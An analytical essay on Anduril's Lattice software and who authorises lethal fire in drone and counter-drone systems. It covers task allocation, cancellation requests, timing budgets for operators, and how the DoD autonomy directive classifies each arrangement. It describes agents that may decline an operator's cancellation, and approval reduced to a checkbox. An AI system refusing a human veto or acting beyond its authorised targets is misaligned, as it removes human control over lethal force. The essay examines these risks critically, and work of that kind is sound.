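Lattice for Mission Autonomy breaks one operator's intent into tasks for a team of machines, as Mako's article for the Lieber Institute also describes. The public schema can represent this division. A task can have a parent task, a team can be its assignee, and its status can list the machines working on it. An AreaSearch task also has fields for participants, prior information, and zones that the machines must stay inside or avoid. Anduril hasn't published how Mission Autonomy divides the work, or confirmed that it uses these public task types to do so.

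Any such program has to choose which machine does each task. For example, drone A can reach a northern sector in four minutes and a southern one in six, while drone B needs five minutes to reach the north and 12 to reach the south. Sending A north and B south takes 16 minutes of total flight time, and the last drone arrives after 12. Sending A south and B north takes 11 minutes in total, and the last drone arrives after six. A sensible program therefore sends A south, even though A could reach the north sooner. If A is the only armed drone, this choice also makes an early strike much more likely in the south than in the north, although the program compared only travel times.

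The program may also choose the route. A person flying the drone might avoid a village without being told to, but software avoids it only if its planning rules cover villages or someone has drawn a zone around it.

The order of attack matters most when the operator has approved a group of targets. Suppose an operator approves six drones labelled hostile, one of which is friendly, and notices the mistake after two launches. If the software chose targets at random, there is a one in three chance that an interceptor is already chasing the friendly drone. If it chose the nearest targets first and the friendly drone was nearest, an interceptor is certain to be chasing it. The operator approved all six in either case, so the record would show the same human decision.

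Giving software these choices makes sense because one person can't plan routes for a dozen aircraft while watching for threats, and a program is less likely to send two aircraft to the same place. An operator could still review the plan before it starts, but reviewing each change is difficult when the software revises the plan every few seconds.

### Cancelling a task

On 14 April 2026, Anduril added a way for outside apps to cancel tasks (Anduril's *Cancel tasks API*). If Lattice hasn't yet sent the task to an agent, Lattice cancels it immediately. If it has, the operator's command becomes a request, and the agent is "responsible for deciding whether cancellation is possible" (Anduril's *CancelTask*). An agent that refuses keeps working and sends back an error explaining why. In Anduril's example, the reason is that the task is already active.

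This differs from Anduril's older *Lifecycle* page, which says that an agent that receives a cancellation request "immediately stops execution". The change takes away less human control than it appears to, because the old rule was an instruction to developers, and no instruction can stop a bomb that is already falling. The new rule at least requires the machine to report that it hasn't stopped, but it also leaves more up to the developer. The sample code uses a switch that, when on, makes the agent refuse every cancellation. That is harmless in a demonstration but would be a bad way to program a weapon, because an attack under way is what an operator most needs to be able to cancel.

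Whether a veto works also depends on timing. For example, a drone might be due to release a bomb 20 seconds after accepting a Strike task, and the bomb might take 12 seconds to fall. At 14 seconds the operator realises that the target is an ambulance, and takes three seconds to press cancel. If the request needs one second to reach the drone, it arrives at 18 seconds, two seconds before release. If jamming delays it by five seconds, it arrives at 23 seconds, when the bomb is nine seconds from the ground. Cancelling the drone's task then cannot stop the strike unless the bomb has its own data link and can steer away.

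The request might not arrive. Lattice sends orders and cancellations over the same connection, and Anduril warns that if it drops silently, an agent can miss a task without noticing. To detect this, Lattice can send regular signals called heartbeats. In one version of the interface they come every 30 seconds by default, and in the other they are off unless the developer turns them on. With the 30-second setting, the drone in the example could lose its connection, drop the bomb and hit the ambulance before the next heartbeat was due. A developer could reduce the interval to one second and program the drone not to drop the bomb if a heartbeat is missing. This would make the veto much more reliable, but would also let an enemy prevent attacks by jamming the connection.

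The operator's screen also has to show whether the agent confirmed or denied a cancellation request. Lattice's reply contains the updated task in either case, so a display that treated any reply as success could show that an attack had stopped when it hadn't. Anduril's *Cancel task*, the reference for the web version of the request, marks it as beta and makes the author optional, so the record may not show who made the request.

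An operator could also intervene by taking over the machine. A preview feature from Anduril lets an operator steer a machine in real time, for example with a joystick, but only while the machine is executing a manual control task. It therefore isn't a general override for a drone in the middle of a strike.

### From a search to a proposed strike

In the following invented mission, the air base sends a team of drones to find the truck from which an enemy is launching attacks. The table marks each point at which a unit could require a person:

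| Step | What software could do by itself | What a person could have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order the search | Create an AreaSearch task after an attack | Draw the search area and no-go zones, then press "Execute Task" |
| Divide the area | Give each drone a sector and a route | Approve the plan |
| Find a truck | Publish a new track | Check the video |
| Look closer | Send a drone on a VisualId task | Approve the diversion |
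| Label the truck | Set its disposition to hostile | Confirm what it is and whose it is |
| Draft the strike | Choose the drone, weapon, direction and time | Check the details and change them |
| Give the order | Create a Strike task as a service | Press "Execute Task", perhaps after a second person agrees |
| Accept the order | Report "wilco" | Arm the weapon separately |
| Attack | Fly to the target and release the weapon | Watch, and cancel before release if necessary |
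| Check the result | Assess the damage and propose another strike | Judge the damage and approve any second attack |

A person could be involved in all ten steps, but the public interface doesn't require one in any of them. A single click to give the order would be enough to put a human in the loop for the use of force. The operator would see one truck in the proposed strike, but not necessarily the four others the drones had passed over.

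Proposals that the operator rejects may also leave little trace. In the process Anduril describes, Lattice creates a task only after someone presses "Execute Task", so a rejected proposal never becomes a task. If an operator rejected nine bad proposals and accepted the tenth, the task records would show one strike, ordered by that operator. Anyone measuring how often the software proposed the wrong target would need a separate log of rejected proposals.

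## Who authorises fire in fielded Lattice systems

Lattice's public interface lets either a person or a program order a strike, so who orders one in practice depends on the weapon and the unit's rules. Public evidence of who gives the order is best for Bolt-M, a small attack drone with its own operator, and much weaker for the Army's counter-drone fire control, where Lattice connects many weapons and one operator may face several attackers.

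### Four ways to authorise a shot

Suppose five drones are approaching the air base. There are broadly four ways for a person to authorise an attack on them:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What the software decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each shot | Whether to attack this particular target now | Which target to propose, and often which weapon to use and where to aim |
| Approval of a group | Which specific targets to attack | The order and timing of the attacks, and which weapon goes to which target |
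| Advance permission | The area, the period and the kind of target | Which objects qualify, and when to fire at each |
| Automatic fire with a veto | Whether to turn on automatic mode, and whether to stop a shot | Everything else, unless the person steps in |

If each shot needs approval, the operator clicks once for each of the five drones. To approve a group, the operator selects all five and clicks once. A commander might instead give permission in advance, ordering at noon that the battery may fire until one o'clock at any drone below 300 metres in a certain area. If the five drones arrive at 12:40, nobody makes a decision about them in particular. In automatic mode, the battery starts firing as soon as the software labels the drones hostile, and the operator can stop it.

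Commanders often combine advance permission with a veto by setting a zone and posting someone to watch it. The two protect against different mistakes. The zone limits what the weapon can hit even if the operator has fallen asleep. The veto can stop a mistake the commander didn't foresee, such as an attack on a rescue drone crossing the zone, but only if the operator notices in time.

The default when nobody acts also matters. If the operator is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval won't fire and an attacker gets through, while one that fires unless someone objects could destroy a friendly drone.

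One weapon may support all four arrangements, and switching between them could be as simple as changing a setting. A demonstration therefore shows only the arrangement the crew used that day, and a company's description may cover only the one it expects customers to use.

### The Army's counter-drone fire control

When the Army chose Lattice in November 2025, Anduril's announcement listed "reducing operator load" among the benefits (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). Software reduces that load whether it only calculates where to aim or also fires by itself, so the announcement is consistent with all four arrangements.

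NextGen Defense used stronger language about the seven-day trial at Yuma, where Lattice connected a new sensor and weapon to "autonomously detect, track, and intercept" drones. This wording doesn't establish who approved the four shots. Read literally, it describes automatic fire, but people also use "autonomous" for an interceptor that steers itself after an operator has ordered the launch.

Two exercises in 2026 connected many more weapons. Flytrap 5.0, a live-fire exercise in Lithuania in May, linked more than 30 sensors and weapons through Lattice, according to Columbus Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*. The Army assessed 12 of them. Anduril called this "autonomy-enhanced fire control", which again could mean better aiming or fewer human decisions.

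US Northern Command, which defends American territory, held the other exercise, Falcon Peak 26.2, at Yuma in September. Vincent (2026), in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reports that at least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones. Some brought interceptor drones and others shotgun-based weapons. All vendors had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice. Vincent does not report who decided to shoot.

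A Northern Command spokesperson told Vincent that the technology has to help identify hobbyists' drones as well as an adversary's. A rule that allowed fire at any drone in a zone would cover both. Advance permission is therefore riskier along the Mexican border, which the exercise imitated, than over a battlefield, where almost no hobbyists fly.

The person at the screen may be a federal agent rather than a soldier. Scher, announcing the counter-drone task force's choice of Lattice in March 2026, wrote that the agreement would let "warfighters and federal agents" share data, coordinate responses and neutralise threats. A soldier and a federal agent may have different legal powers over the same drone, so an installation that serves both would need more than one rule about who can approve what.

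This evidence isn't enough to show which arrangement the Army uses for fire control, and the Army may well use several. For example, a unit could let a jammer act automatically, since a mistake might only make a drone land, but require an officer's approval for each missile.

### Anvil

There is better official evidence for Anvil, Anduril's small quadcopter interceptor. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) says that Anvil tracks small drones autonomously and intercepts them "with human operator command". During a demonstration at Yuma on 10 March 2026, the Marines' system used Anvil to destroy several kinds of small drone. Demarest gave a compatible account in 2023, in which an Anvil flies at its target on a collision course once someone or something has tasked it. The original model rams the target, while Anvil-M carries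 a munition.

The Marine Corps' description fits approval of each shot, but not fully automatic fire. It could also fit approval of a group of shots, because it doesn't specify whether one command can send several Anvils after several drones.

Who identifies the target is less clear. Marine Corps Systems Command says the operator uses Lattice to defeat a drone "once a track has been designated as hostile", without specifying who designates it. In Lattice's public interface, a program can apply that label, so an operator could order an attack on a target that no person has identified.

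As of May 2026 the Marines had not yet fielded Anvil as part of this system. They had installed the system at five bases, but only with non-kinetic defences, such as jamming, which don't physically strike the drone. They plan to have it at 34 installations, with interceptors, by fiscal 2033. The March demonstration is therefore good evidence of how the Marines intend to use Anvil, but it doesn't show how tired crews would use it in routine operations.

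### Roadrunner

Roadrunner is a jet-powered drone that takes off and lands vertically. The Roadrunner-M version carries an explosive warhead to destroy other aircraft, and it can fly home if nobody orders an attack. Launching it is therefore a separate decision from destroying the target, which isn't the case for most missiles.

The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover* relays Bloomberg's account of a demonstration in Nevada in November 2023. It went as follows:

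1. A Sentry tower detected the target drone and sent its speed and course to Lattice.
2. The test pilot looked at images of the drone and manually marked it as hostile.
3. The pilot launched the Roadrunner-M, which sent its own images and sensor data back to Lattice.
4. The pilot ordered it to engage.
5. A proximity sensor registered a successful interception, and the Roadrunner returned to land. It didn't actually destroy the target.

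The approval covered a single shot and was fairly careful, since a person made three decisions and got a closer look at the target before the last one. The case was also easy, with a test pilot and one drone that everyone present knew was a target.

That procedure is harder to reconcile with Anduril's claim that a single operator can launch and supervise several squadrons of Roadrunners, which appears in company text in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats*. With 12 aircraft, each with its own target, the operator would have to make 36 decisions to repeat the Nevada procedure. Anduril's text doesn't specify whether the operator would approve groups instead or the software would make more of the decisions.

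The weapon appears technically capable of much more than it did in Nevada. DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones that it says can perform air defense* (2023) reports that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said it can find targets with its own sensors, calculate a course and engage. Forces News' *Roadrunner-M* calls it "operator-supervised". The Pentagon uses that term for weapons that can select and engage targets unless someone stops them, but the article may only mean that a person watches over the flight. The Nevada account is more specific and comes from a reporter's observation, so it is better evidence of how an operator has used the weapon, but it can't show what the other settings allow.

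### Bolt-M and Altius

Bolt-M is a quadcopter that one person can carry. It has a warhead of up to three pounds for use against light vehicles, trenches and people on foot. Anduril (2024) says the operator decides "where to look, what to follow, how to engage, and when to strike".

TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* describes how an operator uses the drone in a strike. The operator sends Bolt-M to an area, watches its video and draws a box around an object, and the drone then follows that object by itself. The operator can set the distance at which it waits, its angle of attack and how the warhead detonates. Bolt-M keeps following the target until the operator orders the strike, and the operator can switch to a more urgent target if one appears.

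This is the clearest example among Anduril's weapons of a person approving each shot. The operator also identifies the target. Anduril describes the tracking as "target-agnostic", which suggests that the software follows whatever is in the box the operator draws, without having to recognise it as a tank or a truck. These descriptions give no sign that the software would warn the operator or block the attack if the box were around an ambulance.

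Bolt-M is now going to ordinary units. The US Marine Corps ordered more than 600 for $23.9 million after 13 months of testing, with deliveries from February 2026 to April 2027, according to TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*. Anduril had also delivered more than 300 to an unnamed customer, whose rules for authorising strikes may differ. Dan Leighton, who runs the company's precision engagement systems, told TWZ that Bolt-M can already carry out what Anduril calls multi-asset manoeuvres. He didn't explain whether an operator with several Bolt-Ms in the air orders each strike separately.

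Anduril's Altius family also includes attack drones, which are larger than Bolt-M and launch from tubes. They have their own controls and may work differently, so Bolt-M's four decisions are not evidence of what an Altius operator has to approve.

### The YFQ-44A

The Air Force has declared the firmest rule. In its release about the mid-2026 live-fire test, it reserves the decision to fire for a human operator, who it says "maintains command and control of the platform at all times".

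The test followed that rule. Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president for autonomous airpower, described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Lattice received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile "as instructed". Earlier flights with weapons that could not fire had tested the aircraft's handling and its data link to the weapon. According to the U.S. Air Force, testers also checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

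For this one shot, a person approved an attack on a specific target. The target was digital, so nobody had to work out whether a real aircraft was friendly. The Air Force's chief of staff told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but declined to give more details for security reasons. The test is good evidence that the chain from order to launch works, but shows little about how a pilot would choose a target in a crowded sky.

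The Air Force's rule plainly excludes automatic fire that a pilot can only veto. In combat, though, it might allow a pilot to give permission in advance, because the Air Force hasn't specified the "pilot-defined parameters" within which the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence.

The operator may also be flying another aircraft. In Stassis's account, an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" directing an FQ-44 in October 2026. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that on 1 December Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, described a workload that was "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". Cropsey was speaking about operators in general, but then applied the concern to uncrewed aircraft. He described a plan to collect data from a very large number of sensors and pass the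 result to the person "responsible for making lethal decisions", for whom the choice needs to be largely intuitive. A pilot with sole authority to release a missile could still have very little time to think about it.

### When the link is lost

TWZ reports that Bolt-M can finish its final attack run even if jamming cuts its communications completely. This is useful to the soldier because vehicles can carry jammers, and the signal often fades anyway when the drone dives behind buildings or trees. It also means the soldier cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. TWZ describes the human as being in the loop "at least till the attack order is finalized".

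For example, an operator orders a strike on a truck, and the link fails six seconds before impact. If a child runs up to the truck two seconds later, the operator can't call the drone off and may not see the child. A shell or a simple guided missile has the same limitation, but Bolt-M's operator normally has live video and can change targets, and could come to rely on that.

The more important case is a link that fails before the operator has ordered the strike, for example while Bolt-M is following the truck from a distance. The description of the final attack run doesn't cover this. Leighton told TWZ in early 2026 that Anduril uses autonomy "to help bridge comms gaps" while leaving "the key critical choices" to a human. By that standard the drone should keep watching or return, because when to strike is one of the operator's four decisions. But this is an inference from a general principle,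 and Leighton didn't describe what the software does.

Taken literally, the Air Force's promise of human command "at all times" means the YFQ-44A could not start an attack after losing contact. The release doesn't cover what the aircraft does when the link fails. If a pilot has already given permission to fire within certain limits, the engineers have to decide whether that permission ends when the connection does. They could also let it lapse after a fixed time, say 30 seconds. This would allow for brief interruptions while keeping an armed aircraft from acting on an old order.

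### A time budget

These figures are an illustration, not measurements of any Lattice system. A drone is flying towards a base at 50 m/s. A radar detects it 3,000 m away, and the defenders must stop it before it is within 500 m, which gives them 50 seconds. Tracking and identification take 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 20, which leaves 15 seconds for a decision. If five drones arrive together and one operator checks each in turn, the operator has three seconds for each.

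Small changes in the situation have a large effect on the time for one drone:

| Change | Time left to decide |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 15 seconds |
| The radar detects the drone at 4,000 m | 35 seconds |
| The radar detects it at 2,250 m | None |
| The drone flies at 60 m/s | About 7 seconds |
| Tracking and identification take 5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| The interceptor is already airborne and needs 5 seconds to attack | 30 seconds |

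A drone flying faster than about 71 m/s covers the 2,500 m in less than the 35 seconds needed for tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight, which leaves no time for a person to decide. If someone must approve each shot after identification, the base will be hit unless it gets a better radar or a faster interceptor.

Faster software can therefore give a person more time to think. If it saves ten seconds on tracking and identification, the operator's time rises from 15 seconds to 25. But the unit can also use the saved time to give each operator more drones to check. With ten drones, the operator has two and a half seconds for each, less than the original 15.

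With Roadrunner, the operator can instead decide whether to engage while the interceptor is in flight. The last row of the table assumes that the operator launches it as soon as tracking and identification end. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, called this the ability to "launch without regret" (quoted by The War Zone). Luckey said speculative launches let you "buy yourself time" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The table's timings support this approach if there are enough interceptors, but it works less well against the cheapest attackers. Luckey told reporters that Roadrunner was better suited to larger aircraft than to quadcopters, and each Roadrunner then cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

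Group approval replaces five clicks with one, but the operator still has five drones to check in 15 seconds. Advance permission takes the decision out of the 50 seconds, because the commander has already made it, without seeing the drones.

The operator might have longer to prevent a mistake with automatic fire than with approval. If the battery launches as soon as identification ends, the operator can call off the interceptor during its 20-second flight, minus the time it takes to break away. That is slightly more than the 15 seconds available to approve a shot. However, the operator has to find a reason to stop in that time, while an operator who must approve can wait until there is a reason to fire.

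Designers of any such system also have to choose what it does if the operator hasn't responded when the 15 seconds run out. If it holds fire, it needs the operator's approval to engage, but if it fires, it is automatic with a veto, even if its screen has an "Approve" button.

### Anduril's leaders on speed and human decisions

Anduril's leaders have argued for years that the military uses too many people to run its machines. At a briefing in May 2023, Brose complained about "way too many loops", telling Defense One that the existing way of running uncrewed formations was "not going to scale" against China, which has four times as many people as the United States. Anduril's executives said at the same briefing that a human would still oversee the missions.

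Brose applied the argument to air defence just before Roadrunner's launch on 1 December 2023. Brose told reporters, including DefenseScoop's, that to meet attacks in large numbers the military would "have to push greater amounts of autonomy onto the air systems themselves". Brose added that the company was "at the very beginning of that journey" and planned to move on to several aircraft working together. In these remarks, Brose didn't specify whether the added autonomy would include choosing what to destroy.

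In the 2026 interview, Leighton said there are "key decisions the human needs to make" and that the software should give people as much time and detail as possible to make them. An operator who doesn't have to fly the drone can "spend the time interrogating the target", which Leighton expects to make the weapon safer and reduce unintended damage.

The two positions are compatible if software takes over the flying and people keep the decision to attack, but Leighton's version is easier to achieve with Bolt-M than with air defence. Bolt-M can stay in the air for more than 40 minutes, so the operator can often wait for a better view of a truck. At the air base, the attacker determines how long the operator has to decide.

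### Is approval only a formality?

Critics doubt that human approval will mean much at the speeds Anduril advertises. An article in the Columbus Free Press argues that authorisation could become "a procedural checkbox on a decision the software has already effectively made". It asks who would be responsible if Lattice misidentified a civilian vehicle: the operator who approved a solution within seconds, the engineers who wrote the logic, or the officials who certified the system.

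Part of the article's evidence is weak. It attributes to Anduril the explicit claim that Lattice is faster than "human decision loops", but the company's November 2025 announcement used similar words about the attackers. The announcement, as reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Anduril Selected for US Army IBCS-M Programme*, warns that swarms of small drones can strike "before human decision loops close". It also says that current command systems can't "execute kill-chain decisions at the speed required", which clearly implies that Lattice can. The critic may therefore have misattributed the phrase but understood Anduril's sales pitch correctly.

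The article also claims that a weapon that acts before anyone can meaningfully intervene "is not a hypothetical" but Lattice's architecture. The public evidence doesn't support that as a general statement. The Marine Corps describes Anvil as acting on a human command, and Bolt-M doesn't strike until ordered to. The concern that human approval may be only a checkbox is stronger, because it applies even if the software never fires by itself. With three seconds per drone, an operator can read a label and press a button but can do little to check whether the label is right.

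Others expected this before the Army chose Lattice. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts thought that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially with drone swarms. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, told Bajak that the Pentagon's AI at that time was helping people, with "no AI running around on its own". Her description of the military's AI in 2023 is compatible with the other experts' prediction about its future.

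The main reply to the critics is that people also die when approval is slow. Suppose the operator needs six seconds to check each of the five drones properly. In 15 seconds the operator can finish two, so three drones get through. If the operator approves all five at once and every interceptor hits, none gets through, but any friendly drone among them is destroyed too. Which is worse depends on what the drones are carrying, who is underneath them and how likely one is to be friendly. A commander could reasonably accept automatic fire during a missile attack on a crowded base, even though it would be reckless at a quiet border post.

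Tower 22 supports only part of this reply. Delay was deadly there, but the Army had refused to give the base a system that could shoot down drones, so approving shots faster would not have solved the problem.

In his September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth takes the same general view of delay, promising that "self-imposed restrictions" will not hold up protection against drones (Vincent). The restrictions he addresses are slow radio-frequency approvals, safety reviews and permission to connect software to military networks, all of which happen before a weapon reaches its crew. Cutting months from that process could save lives without reducing the time an operator has to decide. But the crew could also get the weapon before anyone has tested whether three seconds is enough for that decision.

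## How Lattice systems fit the directive's categories

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, and in a Lattice installation either a person or software can make that choice. The categories therefore apply only to a particular weapon set up in a particular way, not to Lattice as a product. The three arrangements below are hypothetical.

### An interceptor that waits for approval

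At the air base, Lattice shows a track labelled hostile and proposes an interceptor. The operator checks the camera picture and approves, and the interceptor flies itself into the drone. Because a person selected the individual target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though software tracked the drone and steered the interceptor. It needs no senior review as long as it has no mode meant to let it pick targets itself. Anvil, which the Marine Corps describes as intercepting on an operator's command, fits this case best.

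Whether the interceptor is semi-autonomous or autonomous could depend on what it does when it loses its target. Suppose the target drone drops behind a hangar and another drone appears 100 metres away. If the interceptor attacks the second drone because its seeker confuses the two, the seeker has failed, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the developers programmed it to attack the nearest similar drone whenever it loses its target, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator selected only the first drone. The two attacks would look identical from the ground, so a reviewer would have to read the code or test specifically for this behaviour.

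### A base defence that fires unless someone stops it

If the battery launches as soon as a track is labelled hostile, and the operator can only call the interceptor off, the weapon is autonomous because software selects the target. If the operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, the weapon is also operator-supervised, and the exemption for local defence probably covers it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that the Pentagon had worked with such weapons "for decades", and gave Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as examples (DefenseScoop, 2023).

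Whether the operator can intervene in time depends on the effector. An interceptor that flies for 20 seconds gives the operator some time to notice that its target is a friendly helicopter. If the battery uses a gun whose rounds arrive in two seconds, the operator can't save the first aircraft it fires at but can stop it from firing at a second.

A commander could argue that the gun still qualifies, because the definition concerns only unacceptable damage. During a missile attack, losing one friendly drone might be acceptable. The argument is much weaker if the gun's first mistake could be shooting down a helicopter with 12 people on board. Oktenli writes in the Modern War Institute article that supervision becomes "a formality the enemy can plan around" when machines act faster than people can review their actions.

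If Oktenli is right about a given weapon, that weapon isn't operator-supervised in the directive's sense and loses the exemption. Making a defensive weapon faster could therefore make senior approval necessary, even if its targets and software stay the same. To decide this, officials would need to compare how long trained operators take to recognise and stop a bad shot with how long the shot takes to arrive. No such comparison seems to be public for a weapon linked to Lattice.

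### Machines sent to find a type of target

In the third arrangement, a commander gives six armed drones a search area and an order to destroy any rocket-launching truck they find there. The commander has chosen a place and a type of target, but a type doesn't count as a specific target group under the directive. Software picks each truck, so the weapon is autonomous. None of the exemptions fits a lethal attack that doesn't defend anything nearby, so the weapon needs senior review, even if a supervisor watches all six video feeds and can stop any attack.

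The drones' category depends on whether they report back before they attack, which is unclear. If each drone finds a truck and then waits for an operator to select it as a target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though software does all the searching, sorting and flying. Mako's article for the Lieber Institute describes Lattice on the Fury this way, with AI that only proposes actions.

Tan raises a harder version of this case. A brigade sends a swarm to strike a particular formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 km/h a tank covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, possibly along with tanks that were never part of the formation.

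The answer may depend on tracking. If a sensor has followed each tank since the operator selected the formation, the drones are attacking the selected targets. If the drones instead arrive and search for anything that resembles those tanks, the order has become one to attack a type of target in an area, and nobody has selected the individual tanks.

### One interceptor, several categories

The same hardware can fall into different categories. Suppose an interceptor has a menu that determines what it may attack:

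| Setting | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The track the operator clicked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the interceptor has no autonomous mode |
| Every track on the list when the operator clicked "approve all" | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, on the same condition |
| Every track on the list, including any that software adds later | Autonomous | Needed, unless an exemption applies |
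| Any hostile drone attacking the base, unless the operator stops the shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably exempt as local defence |
| Any hostile drone within 50 km, unless the operator stops the shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably needed, because this is no longer clearly local defence against an attack |

The second and third settings could show the operator the same list and the same button. They differ only in whether the list freezes when the operator clicks. A frozen list is a discrete group of targets that the operator has seen, but approving a list that keeps growing is closer to a standing order to attack whatever the software labels hostile.

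If one interceptor offers all five settings, the answers in the first two rows no longer apply, because the Department of Defense takes every setting into account. The weapon could therefore have needed review because of the last setting, even if the unit that owns it always uses the first.

Tan uses Anduril's Altius drones to argue that policy can determine a weapon's category as much as engineering does. According to Tan, an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Tan concludes that the military reportedly operates the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could be an autonomous one.

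The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do once activated, and a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. An Altius that could choose its own targets but was never meant to would arguably meet both definitions. The directive's flowchart supports classifying it by intention, since a weapon can skip senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". A weapon that contains code for choosing targets would probably qualify if units can't switch that code on. It would be harder to exempt if they can switch it on from a menu and the manual explains when to do so, because an order to leave the mode off doesn't remove it.

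### When a change calls for a new review

Switching between modes doesn't require a new review if the original approval or exemption covered both. Requiring one would be unworkable, because a crew under attack can't wait for two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But combatant commanders must use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing, its operators' training and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A crew that has trained only to approve single shots therefore shouldn't supervise automatic fire, even if the software allows it.

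Software updates are harder to categorize. For a weapon already in service, the directive relies mostly on tests unless an update adds an autonomous mode. Each new or revised "operating state" must go through tailored tests, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one example of what can change a system's operating state. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

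A very small change to the matrix can remove the human decision. Suppose an interceptor has four states: standby, tracking, awaiting approval and attacking. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to attacking changes only one cell in a four-by-four table, but the weapon no longer has to wait for a person. Besides the tests, it would now need either senior approval or an exemption.

An update to a classifier can have serious effects without changing anything in this table. If a new version labels twice as many tracks hostile, the operator gets twice as many proposals and has half as much time for each. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, because a person still approves each target, so the update doesn't trigger a senior review. The directive's rule on substantial changes to algorithms doesn't trigger one either, because it covers changes that take a weapon outside its earlier approval,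 and a weapon that was exempt from the start has no such approval. The main protection for such a weapon is testing to check that updates haven't degraded "critical safety features". It is unclear whether the threshold for a hostile label counts as one.

An update should trigger senior review if it changes who selects the target, or if it makes the weapon noticeably more likely to attack friendly forces or propose them as targets. The second condition requires someone to measure how often it does either before and after each update. Requiring senior review for every classifier update would be a mistake, because crews would have to wait months for fixes to known faults.

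Replacing an aircraft's autonomy software is a bigger change than updating it, and it can happen in flight. During a test flight in February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched between Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind mid-mission. According to Mako, the aircraft completed the same mission points under both. For an armed aircraft in service, any approval would have to cover each program and the switch itself, when one program might hold a target selection that the other had never received.

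Updates may also arrive faster. Vincent reports that Hegseth's September memorandum calls for a single process that would cut the time to authorise tested counter-drone software for military networks from months to days or weeks. That authorisation doesn't concern target selection, but if the software reaches crews within days, testers have less time to notice that a change has created a new operating state.

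### Does accepting a recommendation count as selecting?

How the first arrangement is classified depends on whether the operator's approval counts as selecting the target. The directive's text gives good support for counting it, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon point out targets as long as the operator controls the selection. It doesn't require the operator to have found the target or thought of attacking it. On this reading, an operator who can refuse a target selects it by approving it. Commanders have long approved targets that their staff proposed, and the decision is still regarded as the commander's.

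The opposing reading starts from the definition of target selection, which is the identification of a target "for engagement". Software that picks one track out of 40, matches it with an interceptor and presents the pair for approval has arguably selected a target. If the operator has three seconds and sees only a red icon, clicking authorizes the engagement but doesn't help identify the target. Control over a decision should also include the ability to reach a different one, which is hard for someone whose only information is the recommendation. An operator with three seconds can't question the software the way a commander can question a staff officer who proposes a target.

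The first reading is probably correct for classification, because the directive lists cueing among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do and sets no minimum time for a decision. But the directive also gives the second reading some support, because it requires interfaces that enable operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. A screen that shows an operator only an icon and allows three seconds to decide may well fail that requirement, so a weapon could be classified as semi-autonomous and still breach the directive.

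Because the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, it skips the review in which senior officials would have examined whether its interface allows real judgement. The duty to allow that judgement still applies, but the service buying the weapon has to enforce it on itself. Senator Gallego seems to have had a similar concern. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked how the revised directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations as well as those of the weapons themselves.

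Some design choices would make acceptance more like selection. The software could show the evidence for the hostile label and the other tracks it considered, and let the operator choose a different track. It could also present several candidates without highlighting any, though this would take time that an operator defending a base may not have.

### Is Lattice part of the weapon?

The cases so far have treated the interceptor and the software that commands it as one thing. The directive doesn't settle whether they are, because it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That dictionary has long defined the term broadly as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. Software that an interceptor can't fly without would seem to be included. It's less clear whether the definition covers a program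 on another base that correlates tracks and happens to feed the interceptor.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington research institute, want to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one. They argue that the existing test already concerns function, meaning who selects and engages targets, but that officials still apply it mainly to the drone or munition. In their view, the decision to kill is moving into "orchestration" software, which combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many machines at once. They name Lattice as an example.

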